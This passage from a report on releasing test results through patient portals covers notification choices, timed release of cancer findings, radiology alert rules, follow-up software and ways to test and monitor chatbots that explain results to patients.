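The guide is meant to reduce the anxiety of not knowing what a phrase means or when someone will call, not the distress of serious news itself. Ross and colleagues cite a study of 290,349 patients, who repeatedly refreshed the portal while waiting for 26 percent of their results, and for 39 percent of results from the most sensitive tests. Liz Salmi, the co-author whose brain scan report they reproduce, would prefer to hear from her oncologist in person, but not if that meant waiting 24 hours or longer.

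Nobody has tested the guide. In the survey by Steitz and colleagues, patients who said someone had prepared them for their results were not significantly less worried. Ross and colleagues reply that the survey never defined preparation, so a passing remark counted. The estimate was also too imprecise to rule out either a large benefit or some harm.

An ethics case in the American College of Physicians' *Updating the Information Blocking Rule* shows what the first step could prevent. Ms Maxwell distrusts doctors and has always declined cervical screening, but after several discussions Dr Cameron persuades her to have it. Dr Cameron promises to be in touch as soon as she has reviewed the results, but doesn't mention that the portal may show them first. The screening finds evidence of cancer. If Ms Maxwell sees the results on the portal before hearing from Dr Cameron, she may feel the promise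 was broken, and she now needs to come back for treatment.

Ross and colleagues acknowledge that patients with limited English, unreliable internet access or cognitive impairment are the least likely to find a notification setting. They want clinics to contact these patients directly.

### Recording what the patient wants

Most of the experts AHRQ interviewed wanted patients to choose how they receive findings, but one said that clinics could not manage many different delivery routes. Another said that the notification settings in a phone app were about three menus deep. A third wanted patients to be able to see everything at once, with exceptions such as a tumour marker that stays hidden until the doctor has reviewed it.

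Default settings strongly affect which patients are notified of their results. When one academic medical centre turned off result notifications by default, 42 percent of patients turned them back on within a month. Some of the others presumably did not want notifications, and some may never have found the setting. It would be better to ask patients their preference on the test order, as the Pennsylvania counsellors did, and to offer only two or three choices that the clinic can honour.

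Patients need to be asked separately about sharing findings with relatives, because portals usually let them share either everything or nothing. A woman who wants her daughter to see her scan results may have to show her the rest of her record too.

### Tiered release needs a deadline

Cleveland Clinic's *Navigating the Reality of Timely Access to Health Information* describes a policy that sets release times by type of test. Most results appear immediately, but pathology and cytology (the study of cell samples) results wait five calendar days. Clinicians can also choose a five-day delay for advanced imaging when they order it. Because the wait depends on the test and not on the result, patients can't infer bad news from it. But someone with a harmless biopsy may wait five days for good news. American hospitals have little legal room for blanket delays unless state law requires them.

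According to the Star-Exponent, a Virginia newspaper, the North Carolina health system Novant Health proposes that psychological harm should also justify a short delay, so that a clinician can talk to the patient first. Novant's *When test results outpace care* (2026) opens with Minnie Hughes, who learned from her portal that she had stage 3 breast cancer.

Delaying the release of a report is dangerous if the delay has no time limit. The Academy of Medical Royal Colleges' *Alerts and notification of imaging reports* (2022), British guidance, recommends withholding reports that carry an alert until the doctor who ordered the scan authorises their release. The body of the guidance also allows release at an agreed time, but the summary recommendation omits this. Under the summary's wording, a report that the doctor never opens would stay hidden from the patient too.

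*Failures in communication or follow-up of unexpected significant radiological findings*, a report by England's Healthcare Safety Investigation Branch (HSIB), describes a 76-year-old woman who had a chest X-ray in an emergency department. Doctors there diagnosed a heart attack. The X-ray report identified a possible lung cancer, but it was finished 12 days later, after she had gone home. The emergency department's letters never arrived, and nobody acted on its email. Three months later her GP found the report while looking into her weight loss and cough. She died about two months after doctors confirmed the cancer. HSIB recommended that the health service develop a way to notify patients digitally of such findings after an agreed time. The delay would let the clinician call first, and the patient would still be notified if no call came.

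### What radiologists already do

Radiologists have long had rules for passing on urgent findings. Boland, Duszak and Larson describe three American categories in *Communication of Actionable Information*. Radiologists must communicate the most dangerous findings, such as an ectopic pregnancy, within minutes, and those in the second category, such as an unexpected abscess, within hours. The third category, which includes suspected cancer, allows days.

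These limits apply to telling the ordering clinician, not the patient. The American College of Radiology's *ACR Practice Parameter for Communication of Diagnostic Imaging Findings* says that, depending on the finding, radiologists may tell the patient directly if they can't reach that clinician quickly. Patients who referred themselves, as many do for mammograms, may have no other doctor to tell them.

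The British guidance has specific alerts for cancer, critical findings and significant corrections to earlier reports. Radiologists add the cancer alert even when the referring doctor expects the diagnosis, because it is not always clear what the doctor expected. If nobody has acted after about 48 hours, a results coordination team follows up with the clinicians. HSIB found that opening a report is poor evidence that someone has dealt with it, so acknowledging it should be a separate action, though even that does not guarantee that anyone has booked a follow-up scan.

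The cancer alert covers new cancers and recurrences but excludes the growth of a known tumour. A result like Salmi's, "suspicious for tumor progression", might therefore not trigger an alert, even though it is as serious for the patient as many results that do.

### What should change the route

If the patient could die within hours, whoever can reach them should do so, regardless of the patient's recorded preference. Otherwise, whether to tell the patient yet depends on how certain the finding is, and an AI flag should normally go to a clinician before anyone contacts the patient.

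If a finding is serious, the clinic should call before the patient reads anything. A suspected cancer justifies a call, while a tiny nodule that needs another scan in a year can go in a reviewed draft. The deadline for telling the patient should be shorter when an effective treatment exists, because delay does more harm. If treatment can't change the outcome, the patient loses less by waiting a few days for a meeting with family present.

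The patient's stated wish can change who tells them the findings, when, and in how much detail. The follow-up appointment should stay in place unless the patient understands what they would be giving up and still declines it.

Finally, routing depends on whether anyone is free to call. A hospital can't follow a rule that a specialist nurse phones every patient within a day if it has no such nurse on Fridays. If nobody can call in time, a clear written message with an appointment is better than no message.

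### An invented patient

Maureen Ellis, 66, is an invented patient whose GP orders a chest X-ray for a persistent cough. The hospital uses software that flags suspicious images.

| When | Who acts | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, 10 a.m. | GP | Goes through the five steps and records that Ellis wants a phone call first and agrees to a 48-hour hold on the report |
| Monday, 3 p.m. | Radiographer | Takes the X-ray, which the software flags; nobody contacts Ellis yet |
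| Tuesday, noon | Radiologist | Agrees that there is a nodule and signs the report with a cancer alert |
| Tuesday, 5 p.m. | GP or named deputy | Acknowledges the alert |
| Wednesday, noon | GP | Has phoned Ellis and given her a date for a CT scan |
| Wednesday, 5 p.m. | Lung nurse | Has phoned Ellis if the results coordinator found no record of the GP's call |
| Thursday, noon | Results coordinator | Checks that the portal has released the report, with a reviewed explanation, even if nobody has reached Ellis |
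| Within a week | Radiology department | Performs the CT |
| Until the next step is complete | Results coordinator | Keeps the case open |

The 48-hour deadline comes from the British guidance, which recommends following up with the doctor after that interval. The other deadlines are assumptions about what a well-staffed hospital could manage. On the phone, the GP describes the finding as a spot that needs a clearer scan, not as cancer.

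If the radiologist had looked at the flagged area and found nothing, Ellis would have received a normal report on the portal and no call. But if the software's score was very high, a second radiologist should look before the hospital closes the case.

If Ellis had asked to see everything at once, the report would appear on Tuesday at noon. The GP should then call that afternoon and start by asking what Ellis has read. Her choice would not reduce the hospital's work, and it would give the GP less time.

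The X-ray might instead show a tension pneumothorax, in which trapped air squeezes the lung and heart. The radiologist would phone the GP within minutes or, if that failed, call Ellis and send an ambulance, without first checking her preferences.

Suppose Ellis already has lung cancer and the nodule is new. Under the British rules, the report might carry no cancer alert, so the hospital needs its own rule for sending the report to her oncologist, who should call her with the result.

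For a less serious finding, such as a 4-millimetre nodule on a CT done for another reason, a nurse could check a drafted message and send it with the date of the next scan and a number to ring. If the CT showed cancer that had spread too far to cure, the oncologist could offer to hold the result longer, until Ellis's daughter arrived, but would do so only if Ellis agreed.

If the GP were also on leave while the lung nurse was ill, the report would reach Ellis on Thursday without a call. The accompanying note should give her CT date and the number of someone who will answer that day. A chatbot could explain the report's terms but could not replace that person.

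### Counting the calls

A hospital can estimate the work before it buys the software. For example, it might take 50,000 chest X-rays a year, with the software flagging 10 percent of them and radiologists sending 1 percent of all patients for further tests. Each of those patients might take 45 minutes of staff time, including missed calls, booking and notes. These numbers are invented, though the 1 percent is close to the share in the Central and Eastern European hospitals that Cipriano described.

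If a radiologist reviewed each flag first, the hospital would make 500 calls a year, which would take 375 hours, or an hour and a half per working day. If it called everyone whose X-ray the software had flagged, it would make 5,000 calls, which would take 3,750 hours, the work of more than two full-time nurses. The review would avoid nine in ten calls and spare those patients a fright.

If cases arrived at random, at an average of two per working day, five or more would arrive on about 13 days a year. Each of those days would need nearly four hours of calls. A nurse with only 90 minutes set aside would miss the deadline on those days, so the hospital needs someone who can drop other work. Otherwise it risks ending up like Ningbo, with more flagged patients than its staff can contact.

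### Following the patient until the end

The phone call does not help the patient if the CT is never done. Some hospitals use software that searches radiologists' reports for mentions of nodules and checks for follow-up. *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence as a Safety Net for Incidentally Identified Lung Nodules* describes one such system at a large American hospital. The system processed 76,507 reports and found 389 incidental nodules. Of these, 117 (30 percent) had not had appropriate follow-up, including 24 that were more than 15 millimetres across.

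This is good evidence that the software finds neglected nodules. It is weaker evidence that patients benefit, because the 117 cases led to only 43 extra appointments and 3 procedures. The patients without an extra appointment may have declined, been too ill or gone elsewhere. The software also misses any nodule the radiologist did not mention, because it reads the reports and not the images.

Epic says that a similar program at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta helped 44 patients get cancer diagnoses earlier than they probably would have otherwise. Epic sells the software, and it does not explain in its announcement how it estimated when those patients would otherwise have been diagnosed.

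People still have to do much of the work. At Sutter Health in California, AI flags a nodule, a team from several specialties reviews the case, and nurse navigators contact the patient, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Sutter Health doubles early-stage lung cancer diagnoses*. Geisinger, a Pennsylvania health system, runs one central programme for all its hospitals. A doctor there says in the American Medical Association's *How Geisinger uses AI to ensure incidental findings get follow up* that the programme sees patients "all the way through". A central team avoids the confusion in the HSIB case, where the emergency department had ordered the X-ray but the heart team had taken over the patient.

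Hospitals that add software to flag findings may also need more staff to review them. *Artificial Intelligence* describes a clinic that relied on an existing nurse practitioner and used software to scan 502,632 reports over 26 months. The software found 22,136 reports with positive findings, and 11,797 of those lacked follow-up data, which is more than 20 for every working day. Even a quick look at each would take up much of one person's time.

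### Testing a chatbot on simulated patients

Before a hospital lets a chatbot explain results, it can test the chatbot on simulated patients. *DischargeBench* (Jang, Jang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight LLMs on a related task, explaining to patients what they need to know when they leave hospital. It used 320 cases built from real hospital records. Another LLM played each patient, with an assigned level of education and a personality such as anxious or distrustful, and a third LLM graded the conversations.

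The best model, GPT-5.5, covered 70 percent of the topics it should have. Its simulated patients scored 72 percent when asked afterwards about their diagnosis, treatment and next steps. Unsafe advice was very rare, at about one statement in 10,000 for GPT-5.5. Every model did worst with distrustful patients. GPT-5.5's comprehension score fell from 80 percent with neutral patients to 53 percent with distrustful ones, who often could not restate their own diagnosis.

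This benchmark could help a hospital screen out models, since one that can't get a diagnosis across to a wary simulated patient probably isn't ready for a real one. But doing well on it doesn't show that a model is ready. Jang and colleagues left out patients with psychiatric or cognitive conditions, tested only in English, and have not checked the scores against real conversations. Simulated users did better than real people in the earlier experiment by Bean and colleagues, which is a reason for caution. The benchmark also measures teaching, so a model could do well on it and still handle a patient's first shock badly.

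When grading patients' comprehension, the LLM grader agreed with two physicians less closely than they agreed with each other (0.62 against 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement). When judging safety, it tended to flag harm where doctors did not. False alarms are better than missed harm in a safety check, but staff will have to review them.

### Grading AI summaries

Once the tool is in use, someone has to keep checking what it writes. Researchers at several American institutions, with Epic, developed PDSQI-9, a scale for grading AI summaries of medical records. They designed it from the viewpoint of a clinician seeing a patient for the first time, according to *Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument* (2025). The University of Colorado Anschutz's *Evaluating AI in Clinical Summarization* describes its purpose as supporting clinicians' work.

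It is therefore the wrong scale for a message to a patient. A summary could give a doctor everything and still leave Maureen Ellis unable to say what the spot might be or when her scan is. A scale for patients' messages should test whether readers can say both.

The initial release of Epic's open-source software for testing AI in hospitals did not cover generative AI, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic releases open-source AI validation tool for health systems*. On 3 December 2026 Epic announced a free tool, built with University of Wisconsin researchers, that grades AI-written patient summaries. Automatic grading can check thousands of texts, while a clinician might manage a few dozen.

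Liao and Chen (2026), in *Clinical Practice Enhanced by AI Grand Rounds*, name three pitfalls of evaluating summaries, including with an LLM as the judge. The hospital's cases may come to differ from those used to set up the test, developers may learn to raise the score without improving the summaries, and the judge has its own biases. As a precaution, clinicians could reasonably grade a random sample each month and compare their grades with the software's. They should add extra cancer reports to the sample, since errors there do the most harm and a purely random sample would contain few.

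### When the model changes

A company can update its chatbot without telling the hospital, and the new version may talk about death more bluntly. Harada (2026), in *A Clinical Quality-Assurance Panel*, proposes a check similar to the control samples that laboratories use to test their machines. The hospital would ask the model a fixed set of questions, store the answers, and repeat the questions after an update or an incident.

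Harada had ChatGPT 5.4 compare pairs of items, some of them abstract, as if they were solid objects and say which was harder. On a scale where marshmallow scored 0 and steel 100, kindness scored 14 and death 87. The model gave the same answer in all 64 pairs that Harada repeated. A more substantial rewording of the surrounding instructions changed 3 of 36 answers, so a hospital would have to keep the wording fixed.

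The test used one version of the model on one day, so it shows that the answers are stable enough to serve as a baseline, but not that the panel would detect an update. Even if the panel did detect one, nobody knows whether a model that rates death as harder than before would speak to patients differently, as Harada acknowledges. Hospitals could test something closer to the chatbot's real job by keeping 30 invented reports, including several cancers, having the chatbot explain them after every update, and asking clinicians to compare the old and new answers without knowing which is which.

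### Handing over to a person

A chatbot should pass the patient to a person when the patient asks, mentions suicide, describes an emergency, or asks something about a serious finding that the record can't answer. There is little evidence on how well these handovers work. Automatic triggers may not work, since a crisis banner disappeared when Ramaswamy and colleagues tested ChatGPT Health.

A clinician can sometimes step in before the test. One of AHRQ's experts described a flag in veterans' records for patients at high risk of suicide. A hospital could use such a flag to prompt a clinician to consider in advance whether to call the patient before the result is released. Another suggestion was open office hours, when patients who have just read a result can call the care team. A hospital should test its handover by sending a worried message on a Saturday night and timing how long a person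 takes to reply, because a chatbot may forward messages to an inbox that nobody is reading.

LLMs can also help patients prepare to talk with a clinician. He, Bhasuran and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Question Prompt Lists From Electronic Health Record Data*, had LLMs write questions for patients to ask their doctors about laboratory results. Of 30 questions shown to 134 people with chronic conditions, 25 scored at least 3.5 out of 5 for clarity and 19 for usefulness. Doctors still found some of the questions clinically unsuitable, so a clinician needs to check the list. The study did not cover cancer results, but suggesting an unsuitable question is probably less harmful than giving a patient wrong information.

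### Learning from failures

HSIB counted 41 serious incidents in about 13 months in which a lung cancer diagnosis was delayed because nobody had acted on a scan or X-ray. Those are only the cases that staff recognised and reported, so we can't tell from them how often this happens.

AHRQ describes one institution that combined patients' complaints, staff incident reports, calls to the computer help desk and a staff survey. Patients mostly reported trouble getting into the portal, technical faults and mistakes in their records. Staff reported that patients were distressed and had no one to talk to when results came out. A hospital that collected only patients' complaints might have missed these problems.

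All these channels miss patients who were frightened or falsely reassured and told nobody. Hospitals could phone a random sample of patients a week or two after a serious result and ask when they learned of it, from whom, what they understood and whether they have their next appointment. Callers should be able to book a missing appointment during the call.
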